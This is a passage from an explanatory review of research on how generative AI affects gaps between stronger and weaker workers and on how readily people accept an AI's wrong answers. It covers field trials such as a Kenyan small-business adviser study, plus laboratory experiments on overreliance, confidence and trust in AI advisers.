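The gap between workers can narrow even if nobody checks the AI's outputs, as it did when Asha and Ben both accepted every answer from the better AI. Weak writers can catch up in the same way if they submit an AI draft without reading it and it is better than what they would have written themselves.

Noy and Zhang found strong signs that participants did little to improve ChatGPT's output. In the ChatGPT group, 68 per cent said they had submitted its first output unedited. Participants were active for only three minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and those who stayed active longer did not get better grades. Graders also marked some raw ChatGPT output, and the participants' essays scored no higher. Extra pay for top grades did not change this.

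A rough calculation suggests that copying alone could account for all of the narrowing. It assumes that the 68 per cent who copied received grades unrelated to their first-task grades, and that the first task predicted everyone else's grades as well as it did in the control group, where an extra point on the first task went with 0.49 of a point on the second. Across both groups, an extra point would then go with 0.32 × 0.49, or about 0.16 of a point. The actual figure was 0.25, with a standard error of 0.065, so the narrowing was no larger than copying alone would produce under these assumptions.

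del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this behaviour "passive pasting" and warn that the resulting equality may not last. If the AI's unedited text is already good enough, an employer may not need the person who pastes it.

Copying was also common in Argentina. Among participants who used the assistant, 70 per cent of the less educated and 60 per cent of the more educated pasted its text in full. People who pasted all of it scored about as well as people who pasted only part. This is a correlation, since people chose how much to paste, but it provides no evidence that using the text selectively led to better replies.

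Cruces and colleagues suggest that the more educated group kept a small lead partly because it used the assistant better. Its members gave more detailed instructions about how to reason through the problem, and 22 per cent of them worked through it in planned steps, compared with 14 per cent of the less educated group. It may matter more that fewer people in the less educated group used the assistant at all, 81 per cent compared with 86 per cent of the more educated group. If both groups had used it at the same higher rate, and the extra users had gained as much as the existing ones, the less educated group's average would have risen by about 0.09, more than half of the remaining gap of 0.14.

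None of these experiments measured checking directly. Copying is a poor proxy for not checking, because someone can verify a draft line by line, find nothing wrong and paste it in full. Cruces and colleagues recorded how often participants asked the assistant to validate an answer of their own, which happened for under 3 per cent of the parts of the task in both groups. But in those cases the AI was checking the participant, and the chat log would not show whether a participant had checked the AI's diagnosis by rereading the manager's report.

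The workplace studies have the same limitation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found larger gains among agents who followed the AI's suggestions more closely, but their measure does not distinguish an agent who confirmed that a suggestion was right before sending it from one who sent it without reading it. Similarly, the acceptance rate at Ant Group does not show whether programmers were accepting good code or failing to notice bad code.

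The consulting experiment comes closer, because it included a second task that GPT-4 handled badly. People who kept more of the AI's text did better on the product task and worse on the second one. Copying works well when the AI is good at the task, and most of the experiments that found narrowing used tasks of that kind. They show that the gap between strong and weak workers can shrink without verification, but not how a person who checks compares with an equally able person who doesn't.

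Results can look different when people cannot hand in the AI's text. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had 179 university students spend three days learning how large language models work. Some could study only with ChatGPT, while others could use anything except ChatGPT and similar tools. The students then took an exam with one page of notes. ChatGPT raised scores on average, but neither students' grades nor their prior knowledge of the subject predicted who gained. The gains went mainly to students with high "AI interaction competence", meaning skill at prompting an AI and at filtering and verifying its answers. Students with little of this skill gained little or did worse.

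This supports the idea that judgement matters more when a person has to absorb the AI's answer rather than just pass it on. It is weak evidence about checking, because the measure combines checking with prompting and the students rated their own competence. Students who rated themselves highly may also have differed in other ways, such as motivation, because the researchers could not assign competence at random.

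### What such an experiment can say about inequality

It is tempting to conclude that if AI narrows a gap today, better AI will narrow it further. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, show why this does not follow. In the simplest version of their model, a job consists of two tasks, and a worker's output is

output = √(skill at task 1 × skill at task 2)

When a job consists of two tasks, weakness at either one limits how well a worker does the whole job. If a tool can do one of the tasks, workers use it only if it is better at that task than they are, and its skill then replaces theirs.

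Mira and Tom are invented analysts whose job consists of analysis and writing. Mira's skill is 9 at both tasks and Tom's is 4, so their outputs are 9 and 4. Their employer then gives them a tool that can only write.

| Tool's writing skill | Mira's output | Tom's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 9 | 4 | 5 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 1.5 |

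At first only Tom benefits, because the tool writes better than he does but no better than Mira. Once it writes better than both of them, they write equally well and differ only in analysis. Every further improvement in the writing then helps Mira more, because her analysis is better. The gap between them grows again and eventually exceeds its original size.

Whether inequality falls permanently also depends on how it is measured. Benzell and Myers define it as the difference in output, which falls and then rises. In this example, the ratio between Mira's and Tom's outputs falls to 1.5 and stays there, so the gap in percentage terms shrinks and does not widen again.

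The Argentine experiment could correspond to the third row of the table. Both groups gained from the assistant, and the weaker group gained more, which narrowed the gap. The same is true of Mira and Tom when the tool's skill is 16, although by that point each improvement in the tool widens the gap between them. Comparing one tool with no tool doesn't show whether the gap is still closing or has started to reopen as tools improve. Noy and Zhang's participants used an early version of ChatGPT, and Cruces and colleagues' used GPT-4.1. Both are far weaker than current systems, so neither result shows how today's tools affect the same gap.

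The effect also depends on whether the same people are good at both tasks. Ruth has a skill of 16 at analysis and 4 at writing, which gives her an output of 8. Omar has a skill of 1 at analysis and 9 at writing, which gives him an output of 3. The difference between them is 5, the same as between Mira and Tom. A tool with a writing skill of 9 raises Ruth's output to 12 and leaves Omar's at 3, so the difference grows to 9. The same tool reduces the difference between Mira and Tom to 3.

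Benzell and Myers think that most experiments so far resemble the case of Mira and Tom. People who are good at one cognitive skill tend to be good at others. In a sample of 1,618 Americans, scores on the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, a college admissions test, correlated at 0.61. If AI tools were also better than the weakest workers but not yet better than the best, the model predicts the narrowing that most trials found. The model also allows for exceptions, such as a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs in which the stronger businesses gained and the weaker ones lost.

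Skills at different tasks may be less correlated within a single company than across the whole workforce. If a firm hires people who are all about equally productive, those who are better at one task will tend to be worse at the other, since anyone better at both would work somewhere else. A result from one firm's employees may therefore not hold for the whole workforce.

The model assumes that workers know how good the AI tool is and never use one that is worse than they are, which rules out mistakes such as over-reliance. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that skill in using the technology could be one of the tasks, which would make their predictions less clear-cut.

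Checking could be that task. Suppose AI writes the drafts, people check them, and good writers are usually good checkers. The formula then predicts that the gap narrows at first and later widens as the drafts improve, with checking skill as the only remaining difference between workers. But the formula also implies that checking becomes more valuable as drafts get better, which fits Agrawal and colleagues' opportunity judgement better than Hana's skill at finding errors.

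Output on a single task leaves out much of what people mean by inequality. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that these experiments give everyone the same work, whereas a junior lawyer drafts memos and a partner manages clients and decides on strategy. AI may help the junior more with a memo and still favour the partner, if the firm then needs fewer people to write memos. AI could also have the opposite effect if it lowers the expertise that a well-paid job requires, because more people could then compete for the job, which would hold down the pay of those who already have it.

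## Field studies in which stronger and more experienced users gain more

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested an AI adviser with 640 small-business owners in Kenya and found that the gap between stronger and weaker businesses widened. Unlike customer-service agents or participants in writing experiments, who are given a defined problem, these owners had to decide which problem to work on and which advice to follow.

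The owners ran farms, restaurants, clothes shops, internet cafés and other small businesses. The median owner was 26, had been in business for a year and had a college degree. The researchers recruited them in 2023 through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI, and surveyed them three times before the trial began. They then gave 322 randomly chosen owners an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which the owners used through WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to hear more about one of them. The researchers warned these owners that the advice might be wrong or unhelpful and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to follow.

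The other 318 owners received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Only one owner mentioned the guides when describing changes to their business, so this group shows roughly what would have happened without help.

Over the next two months, owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys, and 97 per cent completed all four. The researchers combined the answers into one performance index. They had preregistered a comparison of owners who started in the top half of the index with those who started in the bottom half.

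On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, in its final version in *Management Science*, reports that weaker businesses with the assistant did nearly 10 per cent worse than weaker businesses without it, while stronger businesses "may have benefited by over 15%". In earlier versions, the loss for weaker businesses was about 8 per cent.

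The table's estimates come from the 2024 working paper and are in standard deviations of the index. The p-values come from the final version and are adjusted for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the assistant had no effect.

| | Effect of the assistant (2024) | 95% confidence interval (2024) | p-value (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.32 |
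| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Difference between halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.02 |

The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones, though the gain could be due to chance. The estimated difference between the stronger and weaker halves also shrank as Otis and colleagues revised the paper, from 0.27 to what they describe as "over 0.20". They had registered four versions of the index, and they acknowledge that the results were weakest when they used a scale similar to a logarithm, which emphasises proportional changes. They argue that this scale is unsuitable because it gives too much weight to businesses that report earning nothing.

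About 36 per cent of the owners had been using ChatGPT at least once a week before the trial, and the assistant's effect on them was not detectably different from its effect on the others. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article by the same researchers, gives the share who had never used generative AI as 80 per cent, which is incompatible with the 36 per cent figure.

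### Why the weaker businesses did worse

Otis and colleagues found that weaker and stronger owners had asked similar questions and received similar advice. The median number of messages was nine for weaker owners and eight for stronger ones. Questions averaged 13 or 14 words in both groups and covered similar topics, and the median owner in each group received 15 suggestions. After finding this, the researchers dropped from later versions of the paper their February 2024 explanation that weaker owners had done worse because they asked for help with harder problems. Some accounts of the trial still give that explanation.

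The researchers also trained a program to guess from an owner's questions whether the business was in the stronger or weaker half. It was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A program that read the assistant's answers did no better.

These tests could have missed a modest difference. The first program's accuracy had a confidence interval of 42 to 58 per cent, and two owners can ask about the same topic when one has a much harder problem. For example, finding more customers is harder for a shop on an empty street than for one beside a bus station. The original explanation is no longer supported, but it could still be partly true.

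The two groups did describe different changes to their businesses. Among weaker owners, 41 per cent of those without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners with the assistant described more specific changes. One rented out gaming accessories in an internet café, another started using a popular detergent at a car wash and sold cold drinks to waiting customers, and a third found another power source for blackouts. Stronger owners with the assistant also used about 20 per cent more uncommon words than those without it, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to mention the AI. Otis and colleagues conclude that the results depended on which suggestions the owners chose and how they carried them out.

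A price cut can easily hurt profits. Suppose a shop buys phone chargers for 80 shillings and sells them for 100, a profit of 20 on each. If it lowers the price by 10 per cent, the profit on each charger falls to 10, and the shop has to sell twice as many to earn the same amount.

But discounts and advertising were not bad for business in general. Among owners without the assistant, stronger ones mentioned them more often than weaker ones (55 per cent compared with 41). The assistant raised the figure for weaker owners to about 53 per cent. If these changes caused the losses, they must have suited the weaker businesses badly or the owners must have carried them out badly, but we can't tell which from word counts.

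Failing to tell good advice from bad would not be enough to explain a loss either. If two of every five suggestions would raise profits by 10 per cent and the other three would lower them by 5 per cent, an owner who picked one at random would gain 1 per cent on average. For the weaker owners to lose money, they must have tended to pick the worse suggestions, or the same suggestions must have been worse for their businesses than for others.

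### How far this is evidence about checking

Otis and colleagues randomly assigned access to the assistant, so they can say how access affected each group. They can't isolate good judgement as the reason the groups differed, because they could not randomly assign it, and stronger owners may also have had more money to carry out a good idea or survive a bad one. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most* reports that the researchers raise this problem for emerging markets, where firms often have fewer resources to absorb mistakes.

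The researchers did not measure whether owners tested a suggestion before acting on it, but they published two full conversations that give some idea. One was with the owner of a fast-food restaurant in the stronger half of the businesses. When the assistant suggested unusual dishes, the owner objected that they would cost more to make and that higher prices might put off customers on low and middle incomes. The owner later tried one special meal, with fair results, before asking whether to replace the whole menu.

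The other conversation was with a milk seller in the weaker half who wanted something else to sell. The assistant suggested other dairy products. The seller tried them, could not find a reliable supplier, reported that customers did not like them, and asked for more ideas. The restaurant owner seems to have questioned the advice before acting on it, while the milk seller discovered its problems by trying it. But two conversations can't show that this difference was typical of the 275 owners who used the assistant.

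The surveys also covered 16 business practices, including looking at competitors' prices and working out what each main product costs. Either practice would help an owner judge whether to cut a price. Access to the assistant had no clear effect on these practices overall. A trial could more directly test the effect of checking by requiring half of the owners to work out what each suggestion would cost before acting on it.

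David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people "need expertise as a complement to AI access". Needing expertise is different from needing to check. An owner who knows the trade may reject a bad idea immediately without verifying it, while one who doesn't may investigate an idea and still misjudge it. The trial is good evidence that people can gain or lose from the same AI tool depending on their existing abilities. It is much weaker evidence that the difference comes from checking, and the warning about bad advice did not prevent the weaker owners' losses.

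### Assigned and self-chosen tasks

In the Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues, the assistant had a report containing everything needed to solve the problem, whereas the Kenyan assistant had only what owners typed. Its instructions were to find out about the business before giving advice, but in the two published conversations it asked for details only once. An owner who did not mention a thin profit margin could therefore receive a suggestion that didn't account for it.

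Owners also had to choose among the suggestions. A business owner who receives about two dozen suggestions over several weeks can act on only a few, whereas a weak writer in a writing experiment can hand in the AI's whole draft and benefit fully from its quality. Otis and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments used tasks where the AI's output was nearly all useful or nearly all harmful, which left less room for the user's judgement. In Kenya, the same conversation could contain both good and bad ideas.

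Business owners also get slower feedback than programmers. A programmer can run code and see within seconds whether it works, but an owner who lowers prices may need weeks to see the effect on profits, and sales go up and down for other reasons. Customers' opinions can mislead too. The restaurant owner pointed out that many customers were only passing through, so their opinions might be a poor guide to everyday trade.

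Mistakes also cost more in Kenya. A bad price cut there reduced the owner's profits, while a poor reply in Argentina could only reduce what a participant earned from the experiment. Higher stakes should encourage people to check. In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker may accept worse results in exchange for less effort, but that explains the Kenyan losses poorly, because the owners bore the losses themselves and following the advice took extra work. Poor judgement and a lack of resources are more plausible explanations. Some of the losses may also have been temporary, since two months may be too short for spending on advertising or new products to pay off.

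Field studies do not always find that AI widens the gap between stronger and weaker workers. Ni and colleagues studied customer-service agents at Alibaba, who dealt with real customers but worked on problems the customers brought to them. Access to the AI assistant shortened chats by 5.7 per cent among the weakest fifth of agents and had no significant effect on chat length among the strongest fifth. The time agents took to identify a customer's problem fell most among those in the middle, by 10.9 per cent, compared with 6.4 per cent for the weakest and 3.9 per cent for the strongest.

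AI does not always favour stronger businesses. In field experiments in online retail, *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found little statistical evidence that AI affected sales differently for larger and smaller sellers, though the estimates often favoured the smaller ones.

The Kenyan trial differed from the experiments on assigned tasks in country, participants, AI model and kind of work, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. A fairer test would use a current model and give the same owners both an assigned problem and free use of the adviser. A better adviser should make fewer harmful suggestions and might ask more useful questions, so less would depend on the owner's judgement. Owners would still have to supply facts about the business and carry out the advice.

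### Experienced developers

Otis and colleagues, in their *MIT Sloan Management Review* article, mention evidence that the most experienced developers at Google benefit most from AI coding tools. A trial inside the company offers only weak support for this. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, asked 96 Google software engineers to each edit the same ten files, containing 474 lines of code, so that a product would record its messages. A randomly chosen half could use three AI tools that completed code, adjusted pasted code or wrote changes from English instructions.

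In a trial at Google, engineers with AI tools were about 21 per cent faster, though the confidence interval was wide. Engineers who spent more hours a day coding seemed to gain more from AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Senior engineers were faster overall, which does not mean that AI helped them more. All participants had worked at Google for at least a year, so the trial could not compare experts with beginners. In larger trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company, less experienced developers gained more.

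The Google trial also provides little evidence about checking. Participants finished only when their code passed every test, so the tests caught many of the errors that a careless engineer might have left in. Paradis and colleagues warned that their estimate might not apply to other tools or later dates, and coding tools have changed greatly since 2024.

A 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, which reported that AI helped the best materials scientists most, should not count as evidence, because MIT said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings.

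### People who have used Claude for longer

*Anthropic Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2026) used data from one week in February 2026 to compare people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with more recent users. The longer-standing users were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. They went back and forth with it more and were less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction. Their requests were also more complex. For each additional year since signing up, the schooling needed to understand a request rose by almost a year.

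Conversations with longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than those with newer users. Part of this difference came from the kinds of tasks they brought, and the gap fell to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task. It was about 4 points after Anthropic also accounted for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country.

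More sophisticated users may have signed up first, and Anthropic acknowledges that its data leave out people who signed up long ago and then gave up. This finding therefore doesn't prove that people learn to use AI well.

Those departures can create a gap between longer-standing users and newcomers even if nobody learns anything. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80 per cent of their conversations and the other half in 60 per cent, for an average of 70. If everyone in the less successful half leaves within six months, the remaining users will average 80 per cent, 10 points more than newcomers. Researchers could separate learning from this selection by following the same people from the day they signed up, including those who leave.

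Another difficulty is that Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. It could count a conversation as a success when the user accepts a wrong answer and thanks Claude, and as a failure when the user notices the mistake and spends several messages arguing. The measure may therefore miss much of the benefit of checking. Going back and forth with Claude is not a reliable sign of checking either, since a user can ask for five revisions of a report without confirming any of its figures.

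### Who uses AI

If experience with AI brings an advantage, it matters who gets that experience first. According to Anthropic, people use Claude more intensively in high-income countries and in parts of the United States with more knowledge workers. After adjusting for population, the 20 countries with the heaviest use accounted for 48 per cent of the total in February 2026, up from 45 per cent in the previous report.

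Differences in use between US states are shrinking. The five states with the heaviest use per person accounted for 30 per cent of the total in August 2025 and 24 per cent six months later. Anthropic estimates that at this rate states would reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, compared with its earlier estimate of two to five years.

These figures describe places and cover only one company's product. They do not show whether a well-paid person uses AI more than a poorly paid neighbour, because heavy use in a rich state could come from its students. Anthropic's measure of education also describes the request rather than the person who made it. Somebody who left school at 16 and pastes in a medical paper would appear highly educated.

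Complex use does not show that use is widespread, either. Anthropic found that requests from some poorer, less educated countries were more complex than those from richer ones, probably because early adopters with technical work still make up most of the users there. As more people join, casual use grows. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations on Claude's consumer service rose from 35 to 42 per cent of the total, and the average US wage for the kinds of work people brought to it fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour.

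The Argentine trial did compare people by their own education, and the less educated group was slightly less likely to use the assistant even though access was free.

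## What people do when the AI's answer is wrong

The researchers in Kenya and Argentina compared people with and without an AI tool, but they could not track what each person did with each wrong answer. Researchers can track this in a laboratory experiment because they decide in advance when the AI will be wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three such experiments, with 1,372 people in total, for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*.

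Their participants answered seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer tends to come to mind first. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants could consult an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

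### How often people follow a wrong answer

In the first study, 359 people tried to solve puzzles in a laboratory. The 121 who had no AI assistant solved 45.8 per cent of them. The others solved 71.0 per cent when the assistant was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Those two averages include the puzzles on which people never opened the assistant, almost half of the total. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

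The assistant misled people less often than the four times in five that they followed it, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and participants without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. If the assistant affected only the 52.8 per cent of puzzles on which people opened it, the overall drop of 14.3 points means that people lost about 27 right answers per 100 consultations when it was wrong (14.3 ÷ 0.528). Most of the others who followed it would have been wrong anyway. The same calculation gives a gain of about 46 right answers per 100 consultations when the assistant was right.

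Shaw and Nave treat following a wrong answer as a sign of cognitive surrender. Their data don't show whether someone copied the answer or worked on the puzzle, reached the same tempting answer and then saw the assistant agree. The difference between how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones is more informative. Someone who accepts everything would score 0, and someone who follows every right answer and no wrong ones would score 100.

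| Study and condition | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

People followed wrong answers almost as readily as right ones, except in the group with pay and feedback. In the second study, which had 485 participants, a time limit lowered accuracy on the puzzles without AI from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. The groups with and without the limit also differed in how well they told good advice from bad, but that difference could be due to chance.

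People had everything they needed to check these answers on the screen, just as Skitka's students had an accurate gauge they could have looked at. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, simple addition shows that the tempting answer of 10 cents is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20 instead of $1.10. The low scores therefore suggest that people often skipped a check they could have done.

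### Confidence and "I don't know"

Access to the assistant also made people more confident. In Study 1, average confidence was 65.3 per cent without the assistant and 77.0 per cent with it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than those who received fewer.

A person who can't tell whether an AI's answer is right can still decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people, on whether AI advice changes that decision. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably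 invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6 per cent. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers they had saved in advance. In the repeat, "I don't know" responses, which included blanks and random typing, made up 44 per cent of answers without AI and 3 per cent with it.

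The third experiment (Study 2 in the paper) also measured confidence. Among people with no money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, while the share of right answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. A later experiment with 843 people (Study 3) shows where the extra wrong answers came from. In the table, the share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting the other two shares.

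| Condition | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no money at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Wrong answers rose by 47 points when no money was at stake. About 30 of those points replaced "I don't know" responses, and the other 17 replaced right answers. So some people followed the AI's suggestion instead of giving an answer they knew or would have guessed correctly.

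This happened even when people had not asked for the advice. In the final experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, as AI summaries do in many search engines. When no money was at stake, "I don't know" responses fell from 35 to 1 per cent, and right answers fell from 27 to 7 per cent.

A guess is sometimes at least as good as an "I don't know." In the conditions without money at stake, wrong answers carried no penalty, so participants had little reason to leave a question blank once they had a plausible answer. The conditions with money at stake are a fairer test, and AI still removed most of the "I don't know" responses in those conditions.

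### What pay and feedback change

Shaw and Nave's third study had 450 online participants. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. The payment and feedback raised the override rate for wrong answers from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. These participants also followed right answers slightly more often than the others did, so they had become better at telling the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones, not simply more suspicious of it.

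People given pay and feedback still followed more than half of the assistant's wrong answers. When the assistant was wrong, they solved 45.5 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 30.7 per cent in the other group. But pay and feedback also raised accuracy without the assistant, from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent. So although people with pay and feedback resisted more errors, they fell further below their unaided score, by 18.7 points compared with 11.7, because they could solve more puzzles on their own.

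Because the same people received both pay and feedback, the study can't show whether pay or feedback mattered more. The experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues offer some evidence about pay without feedback. Participants in their paid conditions gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the experiment shown in the table above, paid participants with AI consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and answered 16 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 11 per cent. The figures in the table imply that paid participants lost about 36 cents each over the six questions if they had AI and about 3 cents if they didn't.

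The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" responses, but it did not in any of the three experiments that tested this. Money had little or no effect, with or without AI, and AI had a much larger one.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without pay. In four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. For example, one question asked whether a billiard ball or an Earth of the same size would be smoother. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

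In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. Its advice in the first four conversations gave it a good or bad record, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The third experiment, with 420 students, was the hardest test. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw a one-line hint from the AI instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

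| Condition | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, students learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, students learned the right answers | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, students did not learn them | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the right answer after each conversation became much more wary of the bad adviser. Without that feedback, the adviser's record had no detectable effect, and the 10-point difference in the second row could be due to chance.

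The first two experiments had the same result when participants were unsure of their own answers. With feedback, 95 per cent accepted the final answer of an adviser that had always been right, compared with 80 per cent for one that had been right half the time and 61 per cent for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90, 88 and 89 per cent.

Feedback also made students more likely to follow a good adviser when it was wrong, which resembles automation complacency. Among students who talked with a good adviser, 67 per cent of those who had seen proof of its record followed its first wrong answer, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not.

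Students in the third experiment could also resist the bad adviser without judging its arguments, by noticing that it was always wrong. This would not help much with a real chatbot, which is right about most things and wrong about some. Shaw and Nave's participants faced a more realistic problem. Their assistant switched between right and wrong answers at random, so they could not use feedback on earlier puzzles to tell whether the next answer was right.

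Some participants in the second experiment seem to have noticed the errors without acting on them. Although nobody told them the right answers, they estimated afterwards that the good adviser had been wrong less often than the bad one. They had still followed both advisers equally often on the final question.

The experiments suggest that feedback matters more than small payments. Feedback alone cut reliance on a bad adviser from 48 to 21 per cent, while payments alone raised right answers by only 5 to 7 points when AI was available. But the tasks differed, and larger payments might have done more. Outside the laboratory, people often don't get feedback quickly. Someone who follows a chatbot's career advice, for example, may never learn whether the alternative would have been better.

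### Human and AI advisers

People usually give other people's advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared human and AI advisers. Some of the 263 people who received advice discussed the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5, and the others discussed them with another participant. Everyone learned the right answer after each conversation, and nobody knew in advance which kind of adviser they had.

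Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83 per cent of the time and with the human advisers 65 per cent. The AI already had an advantage in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. In that conversation, 83 per cent of people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them, compared with 50 per cent when the adviser was human. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI tends to start high and fall when people see evidence of errors.

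An adviser's past accuracy also mattered more when the adviser was an AI. In the final conversation, 90 per cent of people accepted the AI's answer if it had been right four times, and 55 per cent if it had been right twice and wrong twice. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

We can't tell from this comparison whether people trust an AI more than a doctor or an experienced colleague. The human advisers were other members of the public, who had to defend an answer the researchers had assigned to them, and in 48 per cent of conversations it differed from the answer they had first given themselves. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the AI's. Of the participants who talked with the AI, 94 per cent recognised it as one without being told, so they may have been influenced by a belief that AI is good at such questions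 as well as by its arguments.

In the final conversation, human advisers persuaded people 65 per cent of the time when they argued for the truth and 33 per cent when they argued for a falsehood. The AI persuaded people 78 and 63 per cent of the time, respectively. People may have noticed that the human advisers argued poorly when they were wrong, while the AI could defend a wrong answer fluently. The experiment was too small to establish that human and AI advisers really differ in this respect.

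### Who resists

If checking AI output gives some people a lasting advantage, the people who resist errors should differ in some stable way from those who don't. Shaw and Nave measured three traits that might explain the difference, which were trust in AI, need for cognition, and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). They measured fluid intelligence with a two-minute test.

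Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of how people used the assistant. In Study 1, people who trusted AI more consulted the assistant more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In Study 2, people with more trust were again more likely to follow its advice. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the assistant.

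Fluid intelligence strongly predicted resistance to wrong answers in Study 1. In Study 2, it had no detectable effect on how much people followed the assistant's advice overall, whether right or wrong. That measure could miss a difference in resistance, because people who accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones could follow as much advice as others. Intelligent people are also better at these puzzles, so they may have resisted wrong answers because they already knew the right ones rather than because they checked more.

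The results for need for cognition are mixed. In Study 1, people with higher scores consulted the assistant less and did better on the puzzles where it was wrong. But when they did consult it, they were not significantly less likely to follow a wrong answer, so part of their advantage may have come from consulting it less. Study 2 found no significant effect of need for cognition on consulting the assistant or following its answers.

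Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found that a favourable attitude to AI predicted its use but need for cognition did not. They gave 498 American adults four small tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist, with an optional chatbot. Participants used the chatbot on 47 per cent of the tasks, although people in a separate group had predicted they would use it on only 33 per cent.

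In a follow-up experiment by Yu and colleagues, people who had just been required to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5 per cent of the next ones, compared with 27.7 per cent for people who had worked alone. These experiments measured whether people opened a chatbot, which some did only to double-check their own answer. They didn't measure whether people believed its errors, so they don't contradict a link between need for cognition and resistance to wrong answers.

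Shaw and Nave found such a link when they pooled all their studies. For puzzles on which people had consulted an assistant that gave a wrong answer, they compared the odds of following that answer with the odds of rejecting it and solving the puzzle. The table shows how each factor multiplied those odds. For the three traits, it compares people one standard deviation apart, roughly the difference between an average person and someone who scores higher than 84 per cent of people.

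| Factor | Effect on the odds of following a wrong answer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Higher trust in AI | × 4.36 | 2.95 to 6.46 |
| Time limit of 30 seconds | × 3.19 | 1.03 to 9.88 |
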